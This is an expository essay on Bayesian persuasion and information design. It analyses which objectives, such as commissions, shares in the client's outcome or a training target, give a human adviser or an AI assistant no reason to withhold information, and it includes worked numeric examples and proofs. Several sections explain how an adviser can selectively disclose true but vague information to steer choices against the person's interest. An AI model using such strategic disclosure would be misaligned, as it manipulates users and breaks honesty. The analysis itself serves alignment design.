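# Objectives that give an adviser or AI assistant no reason to withhold information

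## Why an informed adviser may gain by telling less

An adviser knows more than another person about a choice that person has to make, and decides how much of that knowledge to share. Financial advisers, doctors and car dealers fill this role, as does an AI assistant when a user asks which laptop to buy or whether a symptom needs a doctor. The person can rarely check what the adviser knows, so much depends on what the adviser gains from each possible answer. Economists study this problem as strategic communication and information design. Part of their work concerns objectives, such as a pay contract or a machine's training target, that give the adviser nothing to gain by withholding information.

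A small example illustrates most of the theory. A client must decide whether to buy a financial product that has a 0.3 probability of suiting them, and the adviser knows whether it does. The client gets 1 for buying a product that suits or declining one that does not, and 0 otherwise. The *state* is the fact that determines the best choice, which here is whether the product suits the client. A *disclosure policy* is a rule that sets the probability of the adviser sending each message in each state. Policies range from saying nothing to *full disclosure*, under which the client always learns the state, with infinitely many in between. The client knows the policy and, after hearing the message, uses Bayes's rule to revise the starting probability of 0.3 to a new probability, called the *posterior*.

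### What information is worth to the person

A message loses information when the sender adds noise to it or merges cases that a fuller message would distinguish. Both are called *garbling*. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of a test that is correct three times in four. Someone who runs the test twice, independently, and forgets the second result knows as much as someone who ran it once, so the single run is a garbling of the double run. Every disclosure policy is likewise a garbling of full disclosure, because a client who knew the state could add the same noise or merge the same cases afterwards.

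Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a garbled source of information never serves a decision maker better than the original, whatever the decision. The proof relies mainly on the fact that a better-informed person can always imitate a worse-informed one. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that someone with the full message can randomly draw a garbled version of it and then act as the holder of the garbled message would have acted. It is harder to prove the converse, that if one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the other must be a garbling of it. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

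In the example, a client with posterior *p* that the product suits expects a payoff of *p* from buying and 1 − *p* from declining, and chooses the option with the larger payoff. That larger payoff forms a V when plotted against *p*, with its lowest point at *p* = 0.5. If the adviser says nothing, *p* stays at 0.3 and the client expects 0.7 from declining. If the adviser discloses everything, *p* moves to 0 or 1, and the client's payoff is 1 in either case.

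For a rational person with fixed tastes, then, free information never hurts, so a well-intentioned adviser should disclose everything. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, give the same answer for standard economics, for Blackwell's reason. This conclusion holds only if the person can use the information correctly, without effort or expense, and cares about it only because it helps them choose well. The theorem doesn't cover a patient whom a diagnosis would torment and who has no treatment to choose.

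### What a sales commission does to the advice

Now suppose the adviser earns 1 on a sale and nothing otherwise. If the adviser stays silent, the client thinks the product suits with probability 0.3 and does not buy. Full disclosure leads to a sale in the 30% of cases where the product suits. But the adviser can earn more by saying "buy" whenever the product suits and also in three out of every seven cases where it does not.

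The client then hears "buy" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of those recommendations are sound, since 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and at a posterior of 0.5 the client is indifferent between buying and not buying. The calculation assumes that an indifferent client buys. Lowering 3/7 to 0.42 would make the client strictly prefer buying and would still produce a sale 59.4% of the time. No policy sells more often than 60% of the time, because a sale requires a posterior of at least 0.5 and posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3, so the share of cases that end in a sale cannot exceed 0.3/0.5.

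| Disclosure policy | Adviser's expected pay | Client's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0.7 |
| Full disclosure | 0.3 | 1 |
| "Buy" whenever the product suits, and in 3/7 of cases where it does not | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), where the adviser is a prosecutor, the client is a judge and the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor designs an investigation that leads the judge to convict 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows that 70% of them are innocent.

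The policy works without deceiving the client, who knows what it is, knows that the adviser chose it to maximize sales, and is still right to follow the advice. But the advice is worth nothing to the client, whose payoff would also be 0.7 if the adviser stayed silent. If *x* is the probability that the adviser recommends the product when it does not suit the client, the client's payoff is 1 − 0.7*x* and the adviser's is 0.3 + 0.7*x*, for any *x* up to 3/7. Any increase in the adviser's payoff therefore reduces the client's by the same amount. Above 3/7, the client ignores the advice and sales fall to zero.

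When this adviser says "don't buy", the advice is perfectly reliable. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that whenever an optimal policy leads the person to take the action the adviser likes least, the person can be certain that the action is right. They mention the car salesman who tells some buyers that a model is not for them and so gains credibility with the rest. A record of advising people against buying is therefore poor evidence that an adviser is disinterested, because an adviser paid only on commission would build the same record.

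### The shape of the adviser's value function

The *adviser's value function* gives the adviser's expected payoff at each posterior, given how the person will then act. Under the commission, it is a step function equal to 0 for posteriors below 0.5 and 1 for posteriors of 0.5 or higher.

Any disclosure policy splits the prior into posteriors that average back to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the converse, that every such split can be produced by some policy. The adviser therefore only has to choose the split with the highest average value. With two states, this can be done on a graph of the value function. A straight line joins the points on the graph at two posteriors, and its height at the prior is the average value of that split. Here the best line runs from the origin to the top of the step at 0.5, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

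If the function is convex, meaning that it lies on or below every line segment joining two of its points, wider splits give an expected value at least as high as narrower ones. The widest split leaves the person certain, so full disclosure is optimal. If the function is concave, it lies on or above those segments, so splitting never raises the expected value and silence is optimal. If the function is strictly convex or strictly concave, the optimum is unique. The client's own V is convex, which is Blackwell's result in graphical form.

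A step function is neither convex nor concave. The jump at 0.5 gives the adviser a reason to disclose something, since the client will not buy otherwise. Above 0.5 the function is flat, so the adviser gains nothing by disclosing more. A client who is certain of a good match brings in the same commission as one who is barely persuaded. An objective that makes the adviser disclose more has to change that flat stretch, for example by adding a share in the client's outcome to the commission. The function can be convex even if the adviser's interests differ from the client's, though how far they can differ depends on the details of the conflict.

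### Commitment, cheap talk and evidence

The 60% policy assumes *commitment*, meaning that the adviser fixes the disclosure policy before learning the state, and the person knows the policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples include a school that adopts a coarse grading scheme, an agency that fixes a procedure for scoring hospitals, and a drug company that has to register a trial's design before enrolling patients. A salesperson talking to a customer usually has no way to make such a commitment.

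Without one, the conversation may be *cheap talk*, in which messages are free to send, bind no one and cannot be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows that when the adviser's information is a number on a scale, the adviser in equilibrium reports, in effect, only which interval the number falls in. In the sales example, the adviser conveys even less. If saying "buy" persuaded the client to buy, the adviser would say it in both states, so the word carries no information and the client does not buy. The adviser gets 0 and the client 0.7, so full disclosure would have made both better off. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) confirms that the prosecutor fails in the same way, because the judge ignores him and always acquits.

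*Verifiable evidence* lies between these cases. The adviser can withhold it but cannot fake it. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025), a message must contain the truth but may be vague about it. The 60% policy fails under this rule, because an adviser who already knows that the product does not suit would always send whichever message sells, and never the message that doesn't, which the policy prescribes four times in seven. Instead, the adviser proves suitability when the product suits, and the client takes the absence of proof as bad news. The product sells 30% of the time and the client gets 1. Economists call this unravelling, after work by Grossman and by Milgrom around 1981.

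Unravelling may fail when the person has only two actions, such as buying and not buying. Titova and Zhang point out that a seller of a high-quality product may then not mind being grouped with sellers of somewhat lower quality, as long as the sale goes through. Suppose the product's worth to the client is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and keeping the money is worth 0.7. Full disclosure sells the product 30% of the time. If the adviser instead says "it is worth at least 0.4 to you" whenever that is true, the client expects a worth of exactly 0.7, which is just enough to buy, and the product sells 60% of the time. By Titova and Zhang's results, this is an equilibrium, and the adviser does as well as it could with commitment. The client's expected payoff is 0.7, the same as under silence, compared with 0.745 under full disclosure. A rule against false statements would not prevent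 this, because the adviser's statement is true.

Commitment is a strong assumption. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the receiver suspects that the sender has run follow-up investigations without disclosing them. If enough kinds of sender are sufficiently likely, this suspicion keeps the sender's payoff below the commitment level in every equilibrium. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), however, finds settings where the sender chooses strategically what to disclose and still obtains the commitment result. It also notes that a sender with a reputation to protect can achieve much the same through cheap talk.

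Commitment is the right starting benchmark for judging an objective, though. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the adviser a larger gain from persuasion, so commitment is the hardest test of whether an objective removes the reason to withhold. Kamenica and Lin also show that, with finitely many states and actions and leaving aside exceptional payoffs, commitment adds nothing for the adviser exactly when some optimal policy involves no randomizing. Full disclosure involves no randomizing, so when it is the best policy for an adviser who can commit, an adviser who can only talk can reach the same payoff.

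### One optimum or the only one

An objective can favour openness in several senses, and discussions of adviser pay often run them together.

*Coincidence of optima* means that the disclosure policy best for the person is also best for the adviser. A pure commission does not achieve this, because the client wants full disclosure and the adviser wants the 60% policy. The two optima can coincide even when the best policy withholds some information. Lipnowski and Mathevet describe a patient who likes good news about their health and would rather not hear bad news that no treatment can change. A doctor who cares only about that patient's welfare will withhold some information, and the patient would have chosen the same policy if asked before the tests.

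Whether full disclosure is *one* of the adviser's optimal policies is a separate question. For an adviser on a flat fee, it trivially is. The value function is constant, so every policy pays the same, including telling the client everything and telling them nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same tie in an example with a lobbyist and a politician, at one exact degree of alignment between the two. Full disclosure is the unique optimum if they are slightly more aligned, and silence is if they are slightly less aligned. Such ties are fragile. Adding a bonus of one cent per sale to the flat fee makes the 60% policy the adviser's best again, because the size of the commission doesn't affect which policy is best. The effort of explaining things properly could break the tie just as easily.

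The strictest property is that full disclosure is the *only* optimum, so that any withholding lowers the adviser's payoff. In the two-state example, this would hold if the adviser received the client's payoff. The V reaches 1 only at certainty, and recommending an unsuitable product with probability *x* would lower the adviser's payoff by 0.7*x*.

Even so, full disclosure easily stops being the only optimal policy, sometimes without harm. Suppose the product may be unsuitable because of excessive risk or excessive fees. The client declines in both cases, so an adviser who shares the client's payoff loses nothing by saying "don't buy" and leaving out the reason. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, for a single choice, each message in any disclosure policy, even full disclosure, can be replaced by the name of the action it leads to without changing either party's payoff. The person will still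 want to follow the recommendation, because the action was best after every message now merged into it.

Blackwell's ranking compares information by its usefulness for every decision a person might face, whereas a bare recommendation serves only one. In an exercise from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, someone guessing between two equally likely states gains nothing from a second run of a test that is right three times in four, because no second result makes it worth changing the first guess. The second run would help if the same person had to decide how much to stake on the guess. Similarly, a client who learns that the fees are the problem can look for a cheaper version of the same product, but one who hears only "don't buy" has no reason to look.

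## Giving the adviser a share in the person's outcome

A commission pays the adviser the same whether or not the product suits the client. The natural fix is to make the adviser's payoff rise and fall with the client's outcome. If the payoff follows the client's utility exactly, no policy earns the adviser more than full disclosure.

### Why full disclosure becomes optimal

Suppose the adviser's payoff is *cu* + *k*. Here *u* is the person's utility, which depends on the person's action and the state, and *c* is a positive number that measures the adviser's share. The term *k* may vary with the state but not with the person's action. For example, *k* could be a salary or a bonus that the adviser's firm pays whenever the stock market rises.

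The expected utility of any single action at a posterior *p* is the average of its utilities in the various states, weighted by the posterior probabilities, so it plots as a straight line against *p*. The person picks the action whose line is highest at *p*, so the person's expected utility follows the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which is always convex. (The client's V is the upper edge of two lines.) The adviser's value function is *c* times this edge plus the expected value of *k*, which is also a straight line in *p*. A convex function stays convex when it is multiplied by a positive number or added to a straight line, so the adviser's value function is convex and full disclosure is optimal.

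The term *k* drops out because the client's posteriors average back to the prior, so no disclosure policy can change this part of the adviser's expected pay. Suppose someone pays the adviser 5 whenever the product suits the client, whether or not the client buys it. Under silence, the client's posterior stays at 0.3, and the expected bonus is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. Under full disclosure, the posterior is 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, which gives 1.5 again. Under the 60% policy, the posterior is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, and the expected bonus is still 5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5.

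The adviser's expected payoff from any policy is therefore *c* times the person's expected utility plus a constant, so the two rank all disclosure policies in the same order. For example, an adviser with time to explain only one of two facts will explain the one the person would have chosen to hear about.

A shorter argument shows only that full disclosure is optimal for the adviser. A person who knows the state takes the action with the highest *u* in that state. Since *k* doesn't depend on the action, that action also gives the adviser the highest possible payoff in that state. Full disclosure therefore gives the adviser the maximum in every state, so no other policy can do better.

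An adviser who shares the person's payoff still wants the person to know the state after learning it, so commitment is unnecessary. Cheap talk can still fail if the person ignores every message. The adviser then has no reason to choose words carefully, and if the words carry no information, the person is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that commitment rules it out, since the adviser's chosen policy fixes what each message means. A shared payoff doesn't rule out babbling, but it does mean that both sides are worse off when it happens.

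### The premises

Three of the result's four premises carry over from Blackwell's theorem: the person chooses well, communication is free and matters only through its effect on the choice, and the person's utility *u* is fixed. If the person chooses badly, the adviser's value function no longer follows the upper edge and may not be convex. If the advice changes *u*, a share in *u* is poorly defined.

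The state-by-state argument needs only part of the fourth premise, shared beliefs. The two parties need a common prior to agree on the ranking of partial policies, but this argument doesn't use the prior. An adviser who initially thinks the product suits the client with probability 0.6 still does best by telling the truth to a client who starts at 0.3. They must, however, agree on what each state implies. An adviser with a share in the client's outcome may prefer to leave out a fund's recent returns if the adviser thinks they mean nothing but would greatly impress the client.

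### When the share is only approximate

Actual pay will rarely equal *cu* + *k* exactly, so suppose it differs by at most *e* for every action in every state. Let *F* be the person's expected utility under full disclosure, *B* the person's expected utility under the policy the adviser likes best, and *K* the expected value of *k*.

Full disclosure then earns the adviser at least *cF* + *K* − *e*. The adviser's favourite policy earns at most *cB* + *K* + *e*. Being the favourite, it earns no less than full disclosure, so *cB* + *K* + *e* ≥ *cF* + *K* − *e*. Rearranging gives

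*F* − *B* ≤ 2*e*/*c*.

The person therefore loses at most 2*e*/*c* by leaving the disclosure policy to the adviser. Doubling the share halves the damage a given stray incentive can do. The adviser's total pay is irrelevant, since a large salary only adds to *k*.

No general bound of this kind can be tighter. Suppose a client chooses among three funds and two states are equally likely. Each of two specialised funds is worth 1 in its own state and 0 in the other, while a balanced fund is worth 0.9 in both. The adviser gets *c* times the client's utility, plus a commission *b* if the client picks the balanced fund. If we count half the commission as part of *k*, the adviser's pay is always within *b*/2 of *cu* + *k*, so the bound is *b*/*c*. Once *b* exceeds 0.1*c*, the adviser prefers to say nothing, so that the client picks the balanced fund. The client then loses 0.1, and when *b* is just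 above 0.1*c*, the bound is just above 0.1.

The bound's weakness is that *e* is the worst discrepancy over all actions and states. One rare case where the adviser has a lot at stake makes *e* large, even if the pay follows the client's interests closely the rest of the time.

### A share plus a commission

Return to the client who is deciding on a product that suits with probability 0.3. The adviser now earns *c* times the client's utility plus a commission of *b* on each sale. With *x* again the probability of recommending the product when it does not suit, the adviser's expected pay is

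*c*(1 − 0.7*x*) + *b*(0.3 + 0.7*x*) = *c* + 0.3*b* + 0.7*x*(*b* − *c*).

When *b* is less than *c*, the adviser loses more through the share than they earn in commission on each unsuitable sale, so their best *x* is 0. When *b* is greater than *c*, their best *x* is 3/7, the largest the client will tolerate. The figures below are for a share of 0.1.

| Commission per sale | Adviser's pay, full disclosure | Adviser's pay, 60% policy | Client's payoff under the adviser's best policy |
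|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1 or 0.7 (tie) |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.7 |

The client gets 1 at every commission up to the threshold and 0.7 at every commission above it, so a regulator improves the advice only by bringing the commission down past the threshold. In this example, a cut from 0.11 to 0.09 raises the client's outcome from 0.7 to 1. A larger cut, from 0.20 to 0.15, leaves it at 0.7.

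The threshold equals *c* only because this client loses exactly 1 from an unsuitable purchase. In general, the adviser has no reason to withhold information if the commission is at most *c* times the client's loss from a bad purchase. If an adviser has a 1% share and the client would lose $5,000 by buying the wrong product, the adviser has a reason to withhold once the commission exceeds $50. When the possible losses vary, the adviser withholds only in cases where the loss is below *b*/*c*, so a small share protects clients only from the largest losses.

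With any positive commission, the value function jumps upwards at a posterior of 0.5, so it isn't convex. Convexity would guarantee that full disclosure is optimal, but it isn't necessary. Full disclosure is optimal whenever the straight line joining the two ends of the graph lies on or above the graph everywhere between them. In the example, this holds as long as *b* is no greater than *c*.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can reduce communication, so looser forms of alignment are no substitute for a share. In the example of the adviser on pure commission, suppose the client becomes keener on the product and will buy at a posterior of 0.3 instead of 0.5. By their definition the two are now more aligned, since the client does what the adviser wants over a wider range of posteriors. But the adviser now says nothing, because the client will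 buy without any advice.

A flat fee is the limiting case where *c* and *b* are both zero, so all policies tie. The adviser then has no reason to mislead the client or to make an effort. Any positive *c* breaks the tie in the client's favour if explaining takes no effort. If it does take effort, the share must be large enough to make up for it. In the example, full disclosure is worth 0.3 more to the client than silence, so if the adviser counts the effort of a proper explanation as a loss of 0.01, the share must be at least one thirtieth.

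### Paying the share in money

The theorem concerns a share in the person's utility, but a contract can only pay money. This makes no difference if the adviser's information removes all uncertainty about what each action will pay. Once the person knows which action pays most, they will take it, and an adviser whose fee rises with the person's gains will prefer the same action, whatever either of them feels about risk. Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), notes that incentives are no problem when one act is best in every state, and full disclosure creates that situation here. The difference between utility and money matters when risk remains after the adviser has told everything, as it does with most investments.

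Economists measure willingness to bear risk by *risk tolerance*, which is roughly the sum *r* at which someone is indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of winning *r* or losing *r*/2. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) studies how a company should treat gambles on behalf of its shareholders. A shareholder with risk tolerance *r* who owns a fraction *c* of the company bears only that fraction of any gain or loss, and so would want the company to judge the whole gamble with a tolerance of *r*/*c*.

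The same formula applies to an adviser and a client. Suppose the adviser's risk tolerance is $10,000 and the client's is $90,000, regardless of their wealth. An investment offers an even chance of winning $100,000 or losing $60,000, and they split the gain or loss in fixed proportions.

| Adviser's share | Adviser's tolerance for the whole gamble | Client's tolerance for the whole gamble | Verdict |
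|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000,000 | about $91,000 | Adviser in favour, client against |
| 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | Both against |
| 50% | $20,000 | $180,000 | Adviser against, client in favour |

The adviser and client agree about every gamble only with the 10% share. With a 1% share, their disagreement gives the adviser a reason to withhold information. Suppose the investment is equally likely to be the original version or a safer one with the same possible win but no possible loss. The client will invest if not told which version it is, but will refuse if told it is the riskier one. The adviser wants the client to invest in either case, and so gains by staying silent when it is the riskier one.

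Ross stated the condition that removes this problem and called it *similarity*. Let *w* be the total payoff and *f* the fee, which may depend on *w*. The client's utility from what is left, *U*(*w* − *f*), must equal a positive constant *a* times the adviser's utility from the fee, *G*(*f*), plus another constant. This is the shared-utility condition from the start of this section, applied to money.

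Many fee schedules might satisfy similarity, but most share the risk inefficiently. A split is efficient only if the client's marginal utility *U*′ is the same multiple λ of the adviser's marginal utility *G*′ at every payoff, since otherwise some reallocation would make both better off. Differentiating the similarity condition gives *U*′(1 − *f*′) = *aG*′*f*′. Substituting λ*G*′ for *U*′ leaves λ(1 − *f*′) = *af*′, so *f*′ = λ/(*a* + λ). This slope is constant, so the fee is a fixed percentage of the payoff plus or minus a fixed sum. Ross reports that any two of similarity, efficiency and a straight-line fee imply the third.

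Only certain pairs of people can satisfy all three across a range of ways of dividing the gains. Each person's risk tolerance must be a linear function of their wealth, with the same slope for both people. The pair in the table qualifies because both slopes are zero. Two people with logarithmic utility also qualify, and the percentage that makes them agree is the adviser's fraction of their combined wealth. A client would have to know the adviser's wealth or risk tolerance to set the right percentage, and few clients do.

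In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), Wilson asked more broadly when a single utility function could describe the choices of a syndicate, a group that must make one decision under uncertainty and share the proceeds. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, restate the answer for members who agree on the probabilities. If all members' risk tolerances are straight lines with the same slope, efficient sharing is always proportional after fixed side payments, and the group's ranking of gambles doesn't depend on each member's percentage. The group's risk tolerance is the sum of the members', which is why the table shows $100,000 on both sides at the 10% share.

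Pratt and Zeckhauser also prove that for every other group, at almost every starting position, there are two gambles the group would reject however the proceeds were divided. Yet the group would accept a coin toss to decide which of the two to take, because each gamble can favour a different member. So no percentage fee makes a client and an adviser with incompatible attitudes to risk agree about every investment.

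Differences of belief are harder still. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, describe two people with logarithmic utility who disagree about the probabilities and share the proceeds efficiently. Together they choose as one person with the average of their beliefs would, though their shares have to depend on which state occurs as well as on the size of the payoff. But if either chose alone under this arrangement, they would still rank projects by their own beliefs. A group can therefore act like one person while its members disagree. This isn't enough to ensure that an adviser discloses information, because disclosure depends on agreement. Wilson had held that, when beliefs differ, a group acts like one person only if each member's share is linear in the payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*,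 showed that linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary.

A fee that isn't linear in the client's outcome can do more harm than a linear fee with the wrong percentage. Suppose an adviser who doesn't mind risk takes 10% of gains and none of the losses, and an investment has an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $60,000. The client expects to lose $20,000 before fees, while the adviser expects to earn $1,000. The adviser therefore has a reason to withhold information that would discourage the client from investing, so a share in the outcome protects disclosure only if it includes losses.

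### Who pays for finding out

So far we have assumed that the adviser knows the state from the start. In practice someone has to read the prospectus or order the scan, and the effort usually falls on the adviser. Harris and Raviv (1979) distinguish this problem, in which the agent would rather work less, from the one Wilson and Ross studied, in which the agent only has a different attitude to risk.

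In the running example, the client gains 0.3 from knowing the state, so the investigation is worth doing if it costs less than that. An adviser with a 10% share gains only 0.03 from it and will skip any investigation that costs more, in which case the client gets honest advice from an adviser who hasn't investigated.

*Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) analyses the general case. A company must pick a project and hires an expert who can choose among several kinds of research. The company doesn't know what research is possible or what it costs. It can't verify the expert's effort or findings, and sees only the expert's report and the result of the project it then chooses. If the expert gets a fraction *c* of the profit, the expert picks the research that would be best if every research cost were 1/*c* times its true size. With a 10% share,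 the expert treats research that costs $1,000 as if it cost $10,000.

The best share therefore depends on costs that the company cannot see. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for the contract with the smallest worst-case *regret*, which is how much less the company ends up with than if it had full knowledge and control of the expert and paid only the true cost of the research. Suppose the best research is worth *v* and the expert gets a share *c* of that value. If the research is free, the company has paid *cv* more than it needed to. If it costs slightly more than *cv*, the expert doesn't do it, and the company forgoes almost (1 − *c*)*v*. Raising the share increases the first loss and reduces the second. The two are equal at a share of one half, where the regret is never more than *v*/2.

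Half the profit is a lot to pay for advice, but no other contract gives a better guarantee. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this holds even for contracts that also reward the expert's forecast of the result, and that only a straight share of the profit achieves this guarantee. In related work, they find that requiring that the expert never prefer irrelevant information to relevant information also leads to a straight share. With *n* experts, each should get 1/(*n* + 1) of the profit, and the worst-case regret rises to *n*/(*n* + 1) of *v*. The regret is this high mainly because some of the experts may have nothing useful to find out. If all the experts can instead do the same research at the same price, and the company's projects either need all of the research or can do entirely without some of it, a better contract exists. For two experts, it gives 40% of the profit to one and 20% to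 the other, although they are identical, and cuts the worst-case regret from two thirds of *v* to 60% of *v*.

A client who knows something about costs can pay the adviser much less than half. Oesterheld and Conitzer's inequality for the company's profit implies that if useful research never costs more than 1% of its value, a 10% share leaves the company with at least 81% of that value. The half share protects clients who know nothing about costs, but most clients know something.

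These results assume that the expert is indifferent to risk and can bear losses. An expert who learns that every project looks bad may wish to withdraw, and an expert with no money cannot pay a share of a loss. Neither problem arises if the company can always walk away at no cost, as the client in the sales example can. Risk aversion is harder to deal with. The adviser in the money example agreed with the client about gambles when given a 10% share, but became far too cautious with a 50% share. As Smith recounts, Shavell and Holmström found in 1979 that the best contract for a risk-averse manager accepts some of this excess caution in order to motivate effort. The share that best motivates research can therefore differ from the share that best aligns judgement.

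Giving the adviser a share also requires a result that someone can observe in time to pay on it. *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021) considers cases where this is not possible, such as an assessment of a policy on global warming or a referee's opinion of a journal article. An expert with no stake in the decision would then rather not make the effort to find out the answer. Azrieli's remedy is to hire several experts and compare their answers. In a model with two possible states and experts who cannot be made to pay fines, the cheapest contract pays them only if all their reports agree. The US National Science Foundation tried something similar in 2013, when it had applicants to one programme review each other's proposals and moved each applicant up or down according to how well their rankings matched the overall ranking. However, experts can also agree without investigating anything, if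 each gives the answer they expect from the others.

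## Conflicts of interest that still leave full disclosure optimal

A share in the person's utility makes full disclosure optimal for an adviser, but some other objectives do too. An adviser may prefer a different action from the person in every state and still gain nothing by withholding information. Whether withholding helps the adviser depends on how the adviser's preferred action changes with the state.

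### A lobbyist with a fixed target

In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, a lobbyist commissions a study to influence a politician. The politician chooses a policy *a* between 0 and 1, such as how strict to make a regulation. The state ω is the policy that would be best for society, and the politician's payoff is −(*a* − ω)². The lobbyist works for an interest group whose ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)*t*, a weighted average of ω and a fixed target *t*, where α is between 0 and 1 and *t* is greater than 1. The lobbyist's payoff is minus the squared distance between *a* and this ideal. Unless α is 1, the ideal is above ω in every state, so the lobbyist and the politician never want the same policy.

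A politician who has seen the study does best to set the policy equal to the expected state, *m*. The lobbyist's expected payoff is then the average of −(*m* − αω − (1 − α)*t*)² over the states that remain possible. Multiplying out the square, and using the fact that ω averages to *m*, gives

(2α − 1)*m*² + 2(1 − α)²*tm* − α²E[ω²] − (1 − α)²*t*²,

where E[ω²] is the average of ω² at the politician's posterior. The last term is a fixed number. The two middle terms are straight lines in the posterior, so no disclosure policy can change their expected value. For the purpose of choosing a policy, the lobbyist's value function is a constant plus (2α − 1)*m*².

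Because *m*² is convex, full disclosure is the only optimum when α is above 1/2, and silence is the only optimum when α is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, all policies are equally good. The target's location doesn't affect which policy is optimal, because the target doesn't appear in the *m*² term.

The figures below are for two equally likely states, 0.2 and 0.8.

| Weight on the truth (α) | Fixed target | Lobbyist's expected loss, full disclosure | Lobbyist's expected loss, silence |
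|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.3924 | 0.3744 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2.2824 | 2.2644 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.1744 | 0.1924 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.0144 | 1.0324 |

Moving the target from 1.5 to 3 makes the lobbyist much worse off under both policies, but the gap between them stays at 0.018.

The threshold is one half because the lobbyist prefers whichever option brings policy closer to their target. Suppose the truth is higher than the politician expected by an amount *s*, and the lobbyist would like policy to rise by α*s*. Disclosure raises policy by *s*, which overshoots the target by (1 − α)*s*, while silence leaves policy unchanged, which falls short by α*s*. Disclosure therefore misses by less when α is above one half. The same reasoning covers a lobbyist who wants policy to overreact to the facts. With α = 3, disclosure produces a third of the change the lobbyist wants and silence produces none. Kamenica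 and Gentzkow confirm that full disclosure remains the only optimum for any α above 1/2.

### Why a constant push does no harm

Consider an adviser who always wants the action to be higher than the person's own best action by the same amount *b*. The adviser's payoff is −(*a* − ω − *b*)², which multiplies out to

−(*a* − ω)² + 2*b*(*a* − ω) − *b*².

The first term is the person's own payoff. The second averages to zero under every disclosure policy, because a rational person sets *a* equal to the expected state and so is right on average, however little they know. The adviser therefore expects the person's payoff minus *b*². Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the loss from a distant target as a sunk cost. Disclosure cannot raise a rational person's action on average, so the adviser does best by helping the person choose accurately.

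By the same calculation, the lobbyist's expected payoff from any disclosure policy is a constant plus (2α − 1) times the politician's. With α = 0.6, the lobbyist ranks all the studies the politician could see exactly as the politician does, as if holding a 20% share in the politician's payoff. With α = 0.4, the lobbyist's ranking is reversed.

For example, a financial adviser who wants every client to hold somewhat more in shares than suits them has no reason to hide anything about a client's circumstances. An adviser who wants to put all clients in much the same portfolio does have a reason, even if that adviser may look less biased because the portfolio is right for the average client.

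When the client could only buy or not buy, as in the earlier sections, a commission above a threshold made the adviser withhold information. If the client instead chooses how much to buy, and the best amount equals the expected state, the average amount bought is the same under every disclosure policy, so a commission proportional to that amount cannot affect the adviser's choice of policy. Any positive share in the client's payoff then makes full disclosure the only optimum, however large the commission. This holds only while the client's purchases move in proportion to the expected state. If the client never buys more than some ceiling, news that raises the expected state above it adds no further sales, and an adviser on a high enough commission would rather give the same report in very good cases as in middling ones.

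### When closer alignment reduces information

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's definition, a change in the person's preferences makes them more aligned with the adviser's if, at every belief, the person's new choice is at least as good for the adviser as the old one. Such a change never leaves the adviser worse off, but the adviser may reveal either more or less information. It has more reason to inform a person who responds to news as it would, but less need to persuade them.

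The examples so far show both forces. The commission-only adviser told a keener client less, because that client needed less persuading. But raising the lobbyist's α from 0.4 to 0.6, which also counts as closer alignment, moves the lobbyist from silence to full disclosure. Lowering the target from 3 to 1.5 counts as closer alignment too, but does not change disclosure. Someone designing an adviser's objective should therefore consider how strongly the adviser's preferred action responds to the facts, since the overall distance between the two parties' wishes is a poor guide.

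### Two general tests

The lobbyist's problem is easy because everything reduces to *m*². Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025), in *Persuasion and Matching*, give a test for a much wider range of payoffs. Write *V*(*y*, *x*) for the adviser's payoff from action *y* in state *x*. Take two states *x*₁ and *x*₂, and suppose the person knows only that the state is *x*₁ with probability ρ and *x*₂ otherwise. Let *y* be the action the person then takes, and let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the actions the person would take if certain of each state. Full disclosure is optimal if and only if

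ρ*V*(*y*, *x*₁) + (1 − ρ)*V*(*y*, *x*₂) ≤ ρ*V*(*y*₁, *x*₁) + (1 − ρ)*V*(*y*₂, *x*₂)

for every pair of states that can occur and every ρ between 0 and 1. In words, the adviser never strictly prefers merging two states to separating them.

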